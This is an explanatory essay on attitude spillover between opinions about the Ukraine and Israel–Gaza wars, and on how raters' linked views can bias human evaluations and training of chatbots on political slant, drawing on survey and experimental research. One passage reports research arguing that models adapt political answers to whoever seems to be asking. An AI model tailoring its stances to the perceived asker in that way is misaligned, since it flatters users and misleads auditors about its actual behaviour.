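# Attitude spillover between simultaneous crises and how people judge an AI system's stances across conflicts

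## What attitude spillover is and why it matters for rating AI systems

Attitude spillover occurs when a person's attitude on one issue changes, or they encounter someone else's stance on it, and this changes how they judge a second issue. Political scientists have long looked for such effects among citizens. Spillover now matters for AI chatbots too, because researchers ask thousands of people to rate chatbots' answers on contested political subjects, and the raters' opinions on other subjects may affect their ratings.

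Suppose an American rater, someone who judges an AI system's answers in an evaluation, firmly believes the United States should keep arming Ukraine against Russia. Her views on Israel and Gaza are milder, but she leans toward continuing military aid to Israel. Earlier in the session she read a chatbot's answer on aid to Ukraine, which mostly presented the case for ending it. Now she reads the same chatbot's answer on aid to Israel, which favors sending less, but less strongly. Asked on a five-point scale whether she agrees with the statement "I approve of this AI response", she picks "disagree".

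The rater is invented, but Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 7,434 Americans the same sentence and scale in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Her situation is fairly ordinary. In April 2026 YouGov (2026) asked Americans about military aid in both conflicts in a single poll, and about three quarters could say whether they sympathised more with the Israelis, more with the Palestinians or with both equally. Shabat, Guy and Radinsky also point out in *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* that people increasingly use language models to explain ongoing wars.

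The simplest explanation of her rating is that she would keep aid to Israel and the answer leans the other way, so she likes it less. This is the agreement effect, and it doesn't involve Ukraine: people rate an answer higher because it matches their own view on that same issue. Stray and colleagues included deliberately one-sided answers in their study partly to measure how much approval an answer can get from people who agree with it.

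But suppose her mark on Israel does vary with something about Ukraine. There are at least four ways this could come about:

- Her opinions on the two wars merely go together, as they do in many people like her.
- Her opinion on Ukraine has changed, and the change has moved her opinion on Israel.
- She has marked down the speaker. The chatbot annoyed her on Ukraine and she holds it against the next answer.
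- The chatbot's own answers lean the same way on both wars, and she dislikes the lean each time she meets it.

Only two of these cases are spillover: when one war changes a person's opinion about the other, and when a person rates a speaker lower on one war because of the other. In the remaining two cases, neither war affects how the person judges the other, but the ratings can look exactly the same.

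### Opinions that merely go together

The vocabulary for this comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. His *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes that some form of "constraint" binds together. Static constraint is how well one opinion predicts another at a single point in time. In Converse's example, an observer who knows that a person opposes the expansion of Social Security, the American public pension scheme, would guess that the person also opposes nationalising industries and steeply progressive taxes. The more often such guesses are right, the stronger the constraint.

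Researchers usually measure static constraint as the correlation between two opinions, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is zero when knowing one opinion doesn't improve a linear prediction of the other, and it approaches 1 or −1 as that prediction becomes perfect.

Two opinions can be correlated even if no one has reasoned from one to the other. Converse thought that logic explains rather little of the constraint in most belief systems and that social life explains more. People in the same social position share interests and information, so they come to share several opinions at once. Parties and movements also spread opinions in "packages", and many followers learn which opinions go together without learning why. Our rater may have picked up both her views from the same politicians without ever comparing the two wars.

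For ratings this has an awkward consequence, which a little arithmetic makes plain. Take 100 people who support aid to Ukraine and 100 who oppose it, and let all of them rate the answer that favours sending less aid to Israel. Suppose that 40 of the supporters agree with the answer and 60 of the opponents do. Suppose also that people who agree give it 0.7 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and people who disagree give it 0.4. (All these numbers are made up.) Then

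- supporters of aid to Ukraine average 0.40 × 0.7 + 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.52;
- opponents of aid to Ukraine average 0.60 × 0.7 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.58.

The gap of 0.06 is the difference in the shares who agree (0.20) times the agreement effect (0.30). Views on Ukraine predict ratings of an answer about Israel, even though nobody in the example thought about Ukraine while rating. Such a gap is a composition effect, meaning that the groups rate the answer differently only because they also differ in their views on Israel. It disappears when the analyst compares people who hold the same view on Israel.

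Two opinions can go together without one influencing the other. *In the Eyes of the Bystander* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected comments by users of the Chinese platform Weibo who had written about both the Russia-Ukraine and the Israel-Palestine conflict. It sorted each user's stance on each war and tested whether the stances were independent. This is a sensible way to look for static constraint, that is, whether the opinions go together. The paper also suggests that a stance on one conflict may influence opinion on the other, but a table of who holds which pair of stances cannot show this, because it would look the same if users had taken both stances from the same newspaper.

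### A change in one opinion that moves the other

Converse separately defined dynamic constraint as whether something else in a person's belief system has to shift to compensate when they come to see one idea as less true or less desirable. Coppock and Green, in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (2022), say more simply that belief systems show dynamic constraint if changing one opinion causes a related opinion to change.

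In the running case, the rater might find the chatbot's argument against arming Ukraine better than she expected, and her support for the aid might weaken. If both her opinions rest on a general belief that America should arm its friends, her support for aid to Israel may weaken too, and she would then judge the second answer more favorably. Her views are firm, so the chatbot is perhaps unlikely to persuade her. But a news report she read the week before could equally have weakened her support.

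Static constraint can be high even when dynamic constraint is absent, because a person may hold a perfectly predictable set of opinions and still change one of them without changing the rest.

To detect dynamic constraint, a researcher has to change a person's opinion on one issue and check whether their opinion on another changes too. Coppock and Green describe this using four quantities: a piece of information about issue A, such as an argument about Ukraine; the person's attitude on issue A; their attitude on issue B; and their belief system. A survey can measure the two attitudes, but nobody observes the belief system directly. Dynamic constraint exists when the information acts through the belief system, so that both attitudes respond. Issue A, which the message is about, is the target issue, and issue B, where the researcher looks for an effect, is a non-target issue.

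If the message in such a test changes opinion on Ukraine but not on Israel, the researcher can conclude that the change did not spread through the belief system. If both opinions change, the researcher can't tell whether it spread, because the message may have affected each opinion separately. For example, an argument that America cannot afford any more weapons for foreigners applies directly to Israel as well as to Ukraine.

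Real events are also poor tests of spillover because they seldom affect only one issue. In October 2026 a Kremlin aide linked the timing of the next talks on Ukraine to the conflict in the Middle East, according to Reuters' *Next round of Ukraine talks depends on Middle East, other factors* (2026). Anyone who changed their mind about both wars that week could have been responding to news about both. Comparing people who followed the news with people who did not is no better, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

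Random assignment avoids this problem because chance decides who reads the message about Ukraine, so readers and non-readers are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the two groups' views on Israel then differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference. Random assignment doesn't show how the message had this effect, which is why its wording matters so much.

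### Marking down the speaker

The rater may instead keep her opinions on both conflicts and change her mind about the chatbot. This is source spillover, in which a speaker's stance on one issue changes how someone responds to what the same speaker says on another. After disagreeing with the chatbot about Ukraine, she may decide that it is biased or not very good, and give its next answer, on Israel, a lower mark than she would give the same words from a stranger. Source spillover can also work in the chatbot's favour. If she liked its answer on Ukraine, she might judge its answer on Israel more favourably.

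An example from Converse helps connect this with dynamic constraint. A person strongly favours a policy and likes a party that favours it too, but the party then switches sides. Once the person can no longer deny the switch, two of the main ways to resolve the conflict are to think less of the party or to change position on the policy. In Converse's terms, the attitude that changes is the less central element in the belief system. Our rater has strong convictions about Ukraine and presumably no great loyalty to a chatbot, so we would expect the rater to think less of the chatbot. Someone who has relied on the same assistant every day for two years and barely follows the war could change their view of the war instead.

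We can distinguish the two processes by asking her directly about Israel and comparing her opinion with her ratings. If her opinion on Israel has changed, her reply will show it, and her rating will rise or fall depending on which side the answer she is rating takes. If she has lowered her opinion of the speaker instead, her opinion on Israel will be the same as before, and her rating should drop even for an answer she agrees with.

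People can also hear that an AI system is biased before they read any of its answers. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment in which people talked with a chatbot about a misconception, measured how biased they thought such systems were and how much they trusted AI. The suspicion in that experiment is closely related to source spillover, but it comes from what people have heard about the system, while in the running case it comes from an answer the rater has read herself.

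### Answers that lean the same way

The remaining explanation is about the chatbot rather than the rater. Both answers in the example lean against sending American weapons, and the rater favours sending them in both wars. She would have marked down the answer on Israel even if she had never seen the one on Ukraine, because an ordinary agreement effect lowered each rating separately.

Across many raters, attitude spillover looks much like a grudge against the chatbot, because those who dislike it on one war tend to dislike it on the other. To tell spillover from a grudge, researchers have to keep the answer on Israel fixed and vary what people saw about Ukraine beforehand. It also helps to know how the answers lean, independently of raters' judgments. Shabat and colleagues approach this for the Russia-Ukraine war by comparing models' outputs with Russian-oriented and Ukrainian-oriented accounts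 of the same events.

A model may not have a single political lean. Researchers often audit models with fixed political questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that these audits partly measure the model's tendency to adapt its answers to whoever seems to be asking. If so, two answers may lean the same way because both questions seemed to come from the same sort of person.

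### Two meanings of issue linkage

The phrase "issue linkage" has different meanings in two literatures. In opinion research, it means a connection people see between issues. The psychologist Mark Brandt, in the Niskanen Center's *How we connect our political beliefs*, describes a belief system as attitudes (and perhaps identities) and the connections between them. News coverage may supply some of these connections. Guo, Vu and McCombs (2012), in *Exploring the third level of agenda setting*, propose that the media can bundle separate things and make the whole bundle prominent in the public's mind.

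In international relations, linkage is a practice governments use when they bargain. Poast (2013) defines it as discussing two or more issues at the same time to settle them jointly. In *The Politics of Linkage*, Stein (1980) describes a state as practising linkage when it makes its conduct on one issue depend on another state's behaviour on a different issue. In a recent example, reported by Politico and relayed by The Moscow Times (2026) in *Russia Offered to End Iran Intelligence Sharing...*, Russia offered to stop sharing intelligence with Iran if the United States suspended its intelligence support for Ukraine. The United States rejected the offer.

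Politicians can link two wars without persuading the public that the wars belong together. In 2023 President Biden wanted Congress to pass military aid for Ukraine and Israel in one bill. Rasmussen Reports polled 987 likely voters about this in early November, using the wording given in its *Questions* (2023). Rasmussen Reports' *Israel or Ukraine?* shows that 50% preferred a separate vote on Israel, 35% preferred the package and 15% were not sure. These answers concern how Congress should vote, and a person could want two bills while supporting aid to both countries for the same reason. A link between the wars matters for chatbot ratings only if the rater makes it, though bargaining between governments may lead raters to do so.

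### Who needs to know

People who run human evaluations of political slant are the first who need to know about attitude spillover. They usually measure either perceived slant, which is the political lean raters see in an answer, or approval of the answer. In the study by Stray and colleagues, each participant received four of 20 issues at random, stated a position on each and rated one answer per issue without knowing which model had produced it. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports on a project in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers head to head, making 180,126 judgements, or about 18 each.

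If the model's name is hidden, participants can't hold a grudge against it by name, but they may still hold one if they assume that four answers in a row come from one system. Outside the study, however, people know which chatbot they are using and remember what it told them last week, so an evaluation that prevents source spillover may be a poor predictor of how actual users will react.

A rater panel split evenly on Gaza can still be lopsided on Ukraine. This does little harm if opinions on the two wars are merely correlated, provided researchers ask for each rater's view on the issue being rated, as Stray and colleagues did. If there is real spillover, researchers would also need each rater's views on the other war and a record of which answers the rater had already seen.

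Attitude spillover probably matters most when ratings are used to change a model. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and Stray and colleagues report that companies have responded by tuning their models against a variety of neutrality tests. Developers can also train models directly on slant scores. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), an AI judge rates each response from 1 (strongly left-wing) to 5 (strongly right-wing) and scores its helpfulness separately, so that the model cannot do well by giving neutral but empty answers. That judge can score each response in isolation, whereas a human rater has her own opinions and remembers the previous answer. She may mark "disagree" on an answer about Israel because she objected to what the chatbot said about Ukraine, and a developer who trains on that rating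 will change what the chatbot says about Israel.

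## How closely people's opinions on different issues and wars go together

In the invented example of 200 raters, 40% of the people who supported aid to Ukraine, and 60% of those who opposed it, agreed with an answer about Israel. Real opinions might be linked more closely than that, or hardly at all. Political scientists have measured such links since the 1960s, mostly for domestic issues, and have disagreed for nearly as long about what the measurements mean. There is much less evidence on pairs of wars, but it suggests that the link is usually weak and runs in opposite directions in different countries.

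### Candidates and voters in 1958

Converse compared two groups of Americans in 1958: candidates for Congress and a cross-section of the electorate. Both groups answered questions on four domestic issues (employment, federal aid to education, federal housing and discrimination in hiring) and three foreign ones (economic aid, military help abroad and isolationism). For each pair of issues he calculated a coefficient that works much like a correlation but suits answers that can only be ranked. These are the averages, ignoring plus and minus signs:

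| Pair of opinions | Candidates | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Candidates' opinions on domestic issues predicted their opinions on foreign issues (0.25) slightly better than voters' opinions on one foreign issue predicted their opinions on another (0.23). Among voters, the average association between opinions on domestic and foreign issues was 0.11. This is close to nothing, because the average ignores signs and would be above zero even if the opinions were related only by chance.

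For someone rating answers about two wars, the pairs of foreign policy questions matter most. Among voters, the coefficient between opinions on economic aid and on keeping American soldiers abroad was only 0.16. Among congressional candidates, whom Converse asked about military aid instead of soldiers, it was 0.19. In both groups, a person's opinion on economic aid was a poor predictor of their opinion on the military question.

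Converse thought that few voters use a broad idea such as liberalism or conservatism to organise their opinions. In interviews from 1960, about 17% of the public showed a broad understanding of the difference between the two terms, and about 37% were entirely vague about it. Many of the others thought the difference was between spending money and saving it.

### How much of the looseness is measurement error

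A weak correlation could also result from vague questions. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that survey questions and their answer options are vague, so a person with a settled opinion may pick "agree" in one interview and something else in the next. He estimated the size of this error, applied the estimates to the main earlier study, and found that nearly all the inconsistency came from the vague questions rather than the respondents.

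Random error weakens correlations in a predictable way. The reliability of a measured attitude is the share of its variation that reflects the real attitude and not measurement error. If the errors in two answers are unrelated to each other and to the real attitudes, then

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

Suppose each foreign-policy question had a reliability of 0.5 among voters, so that half the variation in their answers was noise. Correcting for that noise raises Converse's 0.23 to 0.23 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.46. Candidates presumably found the questions clearer. If their reliability was 0.8, their 0.37 also becomes 0.37 ÷ 0.8 = 0.46, and the gap between candidates and voters on foreign policy disappears. On domestic issues the same correction gives 0.46 for voters and 0.66 for candidates, so some of that gap remains. These reliabilities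 are made up, and the formula strictly applies to ordinary correlations, not to Converse's coefficient. But a good deal of his contrast between candidates and voters clearly depends on how noisy their answers were.

Researchers can also reduce the noise directly by asking several questions about the same subject and averaging the answers, so that the errors partly cancel. If four questions each have a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are unrelated, their average has a reliability of 0.8. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder took this approach in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) and argued that stable policy opinions are widespread among the public, at least within broad domains.

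But the correction can make the correlation too high. Some people agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them, so their errors on two questions are related. This raises the observed correlation, and dividing by the reliabilities inflates it further.

There is also a more basic disagreement about what counts as error. If a woman wants to increase aid to Ukraine in March but keep it the same in June, the correction may treat the difference as error caused by the question. But she may have changed her mind, or never had much of an opinion. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) lean towards the view that such people never had much of an opinion. They found that people hold stable opinions mainly when they know which positions go together and agree with their party. Coppock and Green cite their estimate that only about 20–40% of the American public hold opinions that are constrained in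 the static sense.

Both sides are probably partly right. Single questions understate how closely opinions go together, and an analyst who ignores this will also underestimate composition effects. But in most countries the observed correlation is close to zero, and no correction can turn that into a link.

### Most countries have no left–right package

Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, combined surveys of 2.13 million people interviewed in 155 countries from 2013 onwards. They placed people on up to five scales, including social liberalism (views on matters such as abortion, homosexuality and immigrants) and economic left–right (views on redistribution, progressive taxes and welfare).

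Across the 96 countries where these two scales could be compared, the median correlation was 0.01. The United States had the highest, at 0.54, followed by Canada at 0.48 and the Netherlands at 0.37. In Hungary the correlation was −0.16, so socially conservative Hungarians lean slightly to the economic left. The median correlations for other pairs of scales were also weak, between −0.11 and 0.18.

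Measurement error does not explain the median correlation of 0.01. The two scales have reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.74, so correcting for it would multiply the correlation by about 1.4, which still rounds to 0.01. Reliability may be lower within a single country than overall, but even a fivefold correction would raise the median only to 0.05. A harder problem is that the same question may mean different things in different countries. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the economic scale works less well across regions than the social one.

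Their results also qualify Converse's view that politically attentive people have more tightly connected opinions. Attention to politics seems to connect opinions only where there is an established combination of views to learn. In ten countries where social and economic views clearly went together, the correlation rose from 0.12 among the third of people least interested in politics to 0.28 among the most interested third. In the remaining countries, the two were uncorrelated at every level of interest.

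This matters for evaluations of chatbots because the two large rating studies described earlier both recruited Americans, and the United States is the country where social and economic opinions go together most closely. A panel in Hungary or Kenya would probably look quite different. None of the five scales covers foreign policy, however, so people's opinions about different wars could still be only weakly related in a country where their domestic opinions go together closely.

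### Links across people and links inside one person

Many researchers now describe a belief system as a network. Its points are attitudes and identities, such as supporting aid to Ukraine or being a Republican, and lines join the points that are connected. An attitude with many strong connections is central, and a network with many connections is dense. If the connections are causal, changing one attitude puts pressure on its neighbours to change, and a central attitude should be hard to move because its neighbours hold it in place.

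Connections between attitudes are difficult to identify. Researchers often infer them from correlations across people who each answered a survey once, or from partial correlations, which hold the other attitudes constant. *SimPol* (2026), a simulation of polarisation in European countries, uses this kind of data from the 2016 European Social Survey. Cassario and Brandt (2024), in *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems*, object that such correlations describe differences between people and do not capture how attitudes connect within any one person.

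Two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, each rate their support for military aid to Ukraine and to Israel from 0 to 10. In March, Anna gives Ukraine 8 and Israel 7, while Ben gives Ukraine 3 and Israel 2. By June, both think some of Israel's aid should go to Ukraine instead, so Anna gives Ukraine 9 and Israel 6, and Ben gives Ukraine 4 and Israel 1. In both months, Anna supports aid to each country more than Ben does, so the correlation across people is positive. But within each person, support for aid to Israel fell as support for aid to Ukraine rose.

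The correlation between two opinions can also be zero when everyone strongly links them. Some people connect Ukraine with Israel because they see both as friends of America under attack. Others connect Ukraine with the Palestinians because they see both as peoples living under a stronger neighbour's occupation. Suppose half the public thinks each way, with equal support for Ukraine in both halves. Anyone who turned against Ukraine would also change their view of Israel, but half would turn against Israel and half towards it. A survey of the whole public would find no correlation between the two opinions.

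Cassario and Brandt get around this with the conceptual similarity task, which asks each person how similar various political positions are and uses the answers to build a separate network for that person. They used it in four studies of Americans, with 387, 389, 598 and 1,156 participants. Identities such as partisanship were more central than policy opinions, people with more political knowledge and engagement had denser networks, and central attitudes were more stable over time. Results were mixed on whether people with denser networks have more stable attitudes.

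The task measures which positions a person sees as connected, not whether changing one opinion changes the other. It could still help separate raters who pair Ukraine with Israel from those who pair it with the Palestinians.

### Two wars on Weibo

To measure the link between opinions on two wars, a researcher needs both opinions from the same people. The Weibo comments that Tao and colleagues collected meet this condition. They started with about 200,000 comments and ended up with 4,022 pairs, each by a single user. They labelled 739 pairs by hand, trained a language model called RoBERTa separately for each conflict, and used the two resulting classifiers to sort the other 3,283 pairs:

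| Stance on Russia–Ukraine | Neutral on Israel–Palestine | Pro-Palestinian | Pro-Israeli | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 636 | 375 | 177 | 1,188 |
| Pro-Russian | 415 | 538 | 176 | 1,129 |
| Pro-Ukrainian | 338 | 413 | 215 | 966 |
| Total | 1,389 | 1,326 | 568 | 3,283 |

If the two stances were unrelated, each cell's expected count would be its row total times its column total, divided by 3,283. For users who are both pro-Russian and pro-Palestinian, that is 1,129 × 1,326 ÷ 3,283 = 456, but the actual count is 538. The chi-squared statistic squares this difference for each of the nine cells, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. Here it is about 114 with 4 degrees of freedom. That is far above 9.5, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the association is very unlikely to be due to chance.

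It is also weak. Chi-squared grows with the number of people as well as with the strength of the association, so a large sample can make a faint pattern highly significant. Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size:

V = √(chi-squared ÷ (N × (k − 1))),

where N is the number of people and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. V is 0 when there is no association and 1 when it is perfect. For the Weibo users it is √(114.4 ÷ (3,283 × 2)), or about 0.13. With so many users, even a V of 0.04 would have been significant. Had the same percentages come from 250 users, chi-squared would have been about 8.7 and the test would not have detected the association.

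Among users who took a side on both wars, 75.4% of pro-Russian users (538 of 714) and 65.8% of pro-Ukrainian users (413 of 628) backed the Palestinians. A majority of each camp therefore took the same side over Gaza, and the camps differed by about ten percentage points. With the agreement effect of 0.3 from the invented example, the two camps' average ratings of a pro-Palestinian answer would differ by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

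Much of the association arises because people who are neutral on one war tend to be neutral on the other. Among users who were neutral on Russia and Ukraine, 54% were also neutral on Israel and Palestine, compared with 36% of users who had taken a side. If we sort everyone into neutral and not neutral, V is 0.17. Among people who took a side on both wars, V is 0.11. The tendency to be neutral on both might partly reflect how people write, since a classifier will probably call a short, vague comment neutral whichever war it is about.

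The classifiers also make many mistakes, agreeing with the human labels on 74% of test comments for Russia–Ukraine and 73% for Israel–Palestine. If mistakes on the two wars are unrelated, both labels are right for only about 54% of users, and the real association is probably stronger than 0.13. But if the classifiers mislabel a sarcastic user on both wars, the mistakes are related and could create some of the association. Each test set had only around 150 comments, so the accuracy figures have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

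Most users' two comments also come from different years. Most of the Ukraine comments date from 2022 and only about a tenth from 2023, while the comments on Israel and Palestine run from February to October 2023, so some may predate the Hamas attack of 7 October. A user could have changed their mind about Ukraine between the two comments, which would make the measured link weaker than the link between opinions held at the same time.

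Users usually commented on Ukraine first, but this does not show that the first comment influenced the later one, because an older attitude could explain both. Attitudes to the United States are an obvious candidate. Pro-Russian users tended to blame NATO, under American leadership, for the war in Ukraine, and pro-Palestinian users resented American support for Israel, so a user who distrusts America could reach both stances without connecting the wars. Tao and colleagues also collected posts by five official Chinese news outlets, and "United States" was among the most frequent terms on both conflicts, appearing 1,431 times in 2,008 posts about Ukraine and 211 times in 629 posts about Israel and Palestine.

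### American parties pull the link the other way

Polls cover a broader public than Weibo comments do, but pollsters usually publish the answers on each war separately, broken down by party or age. They seldom show how people who gave one answer on Ukraine answered on Gaza. It is almost impossible to tell from separate totals how closely the two opinions go together. In AP-NORC's *Six in 10 say it's important to negotiate a permanent ceasefire* (2025), about 60% of Americans thought a negotiated ceasefire was important in each of the two wars. The share who thought so about both could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

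Differences between the parties are more informative. YouGov (2023) asked 1,500 American adult citizens about both wars in November 2023. Half of Republicans wanted to cut military aid to Ukraine, compared with 12% of Democrats, but Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of increasing military aid to Israel. CBS News found a similar reversal on sending weapons, although a majority of Americans favoured arming Israel at the time. By YouGov's April 2026 poll, the gap over Ukraine had narrowed, with 37% of Republicans and under 10% of Democrats wanting to reduce or stop the aid. On Israel, 70% of Republicans sympathised more with the Israelis, compared with 17% of Democrats, according to 2026 Gallup figures reported by DW.

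We can estimate how strongly party differences alone would link opinions on Ukraine and Israel. Suppose a group has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, 37% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats want to cut aid to Ukraine, and 70% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats side with Israel. Suppose also that the two opinions are unrelated within each party. Then 59% of the people who would cut aid to Ukraine side with Israel, compared with 39% of everyone else. This 20-point gap is the same size as the one in the invented rating example and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17.

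In the American calculation, the link would be somewhat stronger than among the Weibo users who took sides, and in the opposite direction. People who want to keep arming Ukraine are less likely to favour Israel in that calculation, whereas pro-Ukrainian Weibo users were more likely than pro-Russian users to favour Israel.

The correlation can also change quickly. In March 2025, YouGov found that 60% of Republicans wanted to cut or stop aid to Ukraine. Using that figure and keeping the others the same gives a correlation of 0.28. It would have dropped to 0.17 in about a year because Republicans softened on Ukraine, even if nobody had changed their mind about Israel.

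The weak point in this calculation is its assumption about how the two opinions are related within each party. Republicans who want America to play an active role abroad may well want to arm both countries, while those who don't may want to arm neither. This would create a positive link within the party and offset some of the negative link between the parties. Our rater, who favours aid to both Ukraine and Israel, could easily be a Republican who wants an active role abroad. To find out how common such people are, a pollster would have to cross-tabulate the two answers within each party.

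*81% of Adult Democrats Sympathize with Ukraine*, from the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, reports a July 2025 Economist/YouGov poll in which 81% of Democrats sympathised with Ukraine and 14% with Israel. At most 14% can have sympathised with both countries, so most Democrats, at least 67%, sympathised with Ukraine but not with Israel.

Age matters much more for views on Gaza than for views on Ukraine. In the same July 2025 poll, 44% of Americans aged 18 to 29 sided with the Palestinians and 14% with Israel. Among those aged 65 and over, 14% sided with the Palestinians and 47% with Israel. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The World at War* (2024) similarly found that generation and race shaped views on Gaza more than views on Ukraine, where party made a great deal of difference. A young Democrat and an old one will probably agree about Ukraine but may well disagree about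 Israel. A panel that matches the public by party but not by age could therefore look balanced on Ukraine but be lopsided on Gaza.

Opinion on one war can also move quickly among people with no party to follow. Gallup found that independents favoured the Israelis by 42% to 34% in 2025 and the Palestinians by 41% to 30% a year later.

### Europe, Russia and the war with Iran

Austrians' views on the wars in Ukraine and Gaza seem to follow different political divides. In *Ukraine, Gaza, and U.S. Leadership*, Zwittlinger and Heinisch analysed an original survey of the Austrian public. Views on sanctions against Russia and aid to Ukraine divided the far right from the Greens, while views on Israel's right of self-defence and human rights in Gaza divided the centre-right from the far left. Knowing that an Austrian votes Green would therefore help us guess their view of Ukraine more than their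 view of Gaza.

Attitudes to American world leadership played a part in both cases, as they may have done on Weibo. In the analysis, they partly accounted for the connection between the political divides and people's views on each war. But the far left and the far right oppose American leadership for different reasons, so two Austrians can distrust America equally and still disagree about one or both of the wars.

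Parties with similar ideologies do not always take the same positions on both the Ukraine and Gaza wars. *Comparing radical left parties' positions on Ukraine and Israel* examined 25 European parties. None was friendly to Israel, and their hostility tended to grow as the Gaza war continued, but they remained deeply divided over Russia and Ukraine. Voters who adopt a radical left party's positions on both wars could therefore hold different combinations of views in different countries.

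In Russia, age may link opinions on the two wars in the opposite direction from party in the United States. Dolce reports in an analysis for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs that young Russians are far less likely than their elders to support the military operation in Ukraine. They also view Israel more favourably, whereas young Americans view it less favourably. Dolce suggests that young Russians may be projecting their position on their own country's war onto the Middle East, and that they could also be voicing opposition to the state's account of both conflicts. The difference between age groups fits either explanation, but projection would be spillover, while distrust of the state would be a common cause of two separate opinions.

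Polls on the 2026 war with Iran offer more evidence about how worried people are than about how their sympathies relate to their views on other wars. Euronews (2026) reported April Ipsos research in which three quarters of Dutch respondents found the new Middle East war more worrying than the fighting in Ukraine and Gaza. The question did make each respondent compare the wars, but people can worry about a war without taking a side in it, for instance because of its effect on prices. In France, 65% of respondents wanted measures to freeze or lower the cost of fuel.

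Comparisons of this kind can still show which war a rater is likely to care about more. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 which war posed the bigger threat to the United States, 34% said they were equally threatening. Republicans named the Israel-Hamas war more often than the war in Ukraine (37% to 9%), while Democrats named Ukraine more often (30% to 17%). A panel balanced by party could therefore contain many people who care most about the answer on Ukraine and many others who care most about the answer on Israel.

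## Whether a change of opinion on one issue changes opinions on others

Americans who want to cut aid to Ukraine are somewhat more likely than other Americans to side with Israel, but this doesn't show that changing their minds about Ukraine would change their views on Israel. Experiments on domestic issues suggest that persuading people on one issue usually has very little effect on their other opinions. But after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Europeans changed their minds about subjects as remote from the war as income redistribution. Both findings can be right, because a war, unlike most newspaper articles, bears directly on many subjects.

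### What the test can and can't show

Coppock and Green give randomly chosen people information about issue A, then ask everyone for their opinions on issues A and B. The information has to change opinions on A, since otherwise there is no change that could spread to B.

Coppock and Green's *Supplementary Materials* (2020) lists the 32 causal models that its assumptions allow for how information, a belief system and opinions on two issues, A and B, could affect each other. In three models the information changes opinion on A only, and none of these involves dynamic constraint, in which a belief system passes a change of opinion on one issue to another. In 17 models both opinions change, but only eight of these involve dynamic constraint. Under these assumptions, a change of opinion on A alone therefore rules out dynamic constraint, but a change on both issues does not confirm it.

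It also uses averages, so it can miss spillover that moves people's opinions in opposite directions. This might happen if some panel members associate Ukraine with Israel and others associate it with the Palestinians.

### Four op-eds and sixteen questions

For their main experiment, Coppock and Green used four libertarian newspaper opinion pieces that they already knew to be persuasive. One opposed more tax money for transport infrastructure after an Amtrak train crash. In another, Senator Rand Paul called for a flat income tax of 14.5%. A third attacked the way the government pays for veterans' care, and the fourth defended Wall Street.

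Each participant read one op-ed or none, then answered 16 questions, four on each issue, so each op-ed had one target issue and three non-target issues. Coppock and Green ran the experiment on workers from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, on respondents from the survey supplier Lucid, and on an "elite" sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. In the elite sample, 97% read the news at least daily.

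| Sample | People | Average correlation between opinions on different issues | Effect on target issue | Effect on non-target issues | Spillover as a share of the direct effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | 3,001 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.8% (−8.1% to 8.7%) |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 6.4% (−25.7% to 26.2%) |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 | −9.4% (−24% to 5%) |

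The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.42, which is large for one op-ed, would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 66th percentile if the answers follow a bell curve.

Coppock and Green found that 39 of the 48 effects they estimated on target issues were statistically significant, compared with nine of the 144 effects on non-target issues. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results among those 144 at a 5% threshold, and none of the nine remained significant after a standard correction for running many tests. When Coppock and Green surveyed participants again after ten days and after a month, the op-eds still had an effect on their target issues and none on the others.

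The published article puts the average spillover across the three samples at 1.4% of the direct effect. The later *Errata* corrects this to −1.7%, with an unchanged 95% interval of −8% to 6%. The change of sign makes little practical difference because both figures are close to zero. If the interval's upper limit of 6% applied to wars, a message that moved opinion on Ukraine by 0.42 standard deviations would move opinion on Israel by at most about 0.025 standard deviations.

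Elites' opinions on different issues were much more closely correlated than other people's, but Coppock and Green conclude that elites do not adjust one opinion to fit another either. However, the op-eds persuaded elites less, so the interval around the estimate is wide, and as much as a quarter of any change in one opinion could carry over to another.

It's also not obvious that a reader who accepted one of the op-eds should have changed her mind about the other issues. Coppock and Green think the op-eds share a criticism of wasteful government and of interference in markets. But the piece on veterans mainly argues that Congress hides the future cost of caring for them, which makes it easier to start wars. Its authors say their plan should appeal to antiwar Democrats. Such a Democrat could agree with the whole piece and still have no reason to want a flat tax.

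### Closer issues and a stronger push

Coppock and Green's next experiment used more closely related issues. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random half, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". Adding these words raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points in a replication with 2,954 people.

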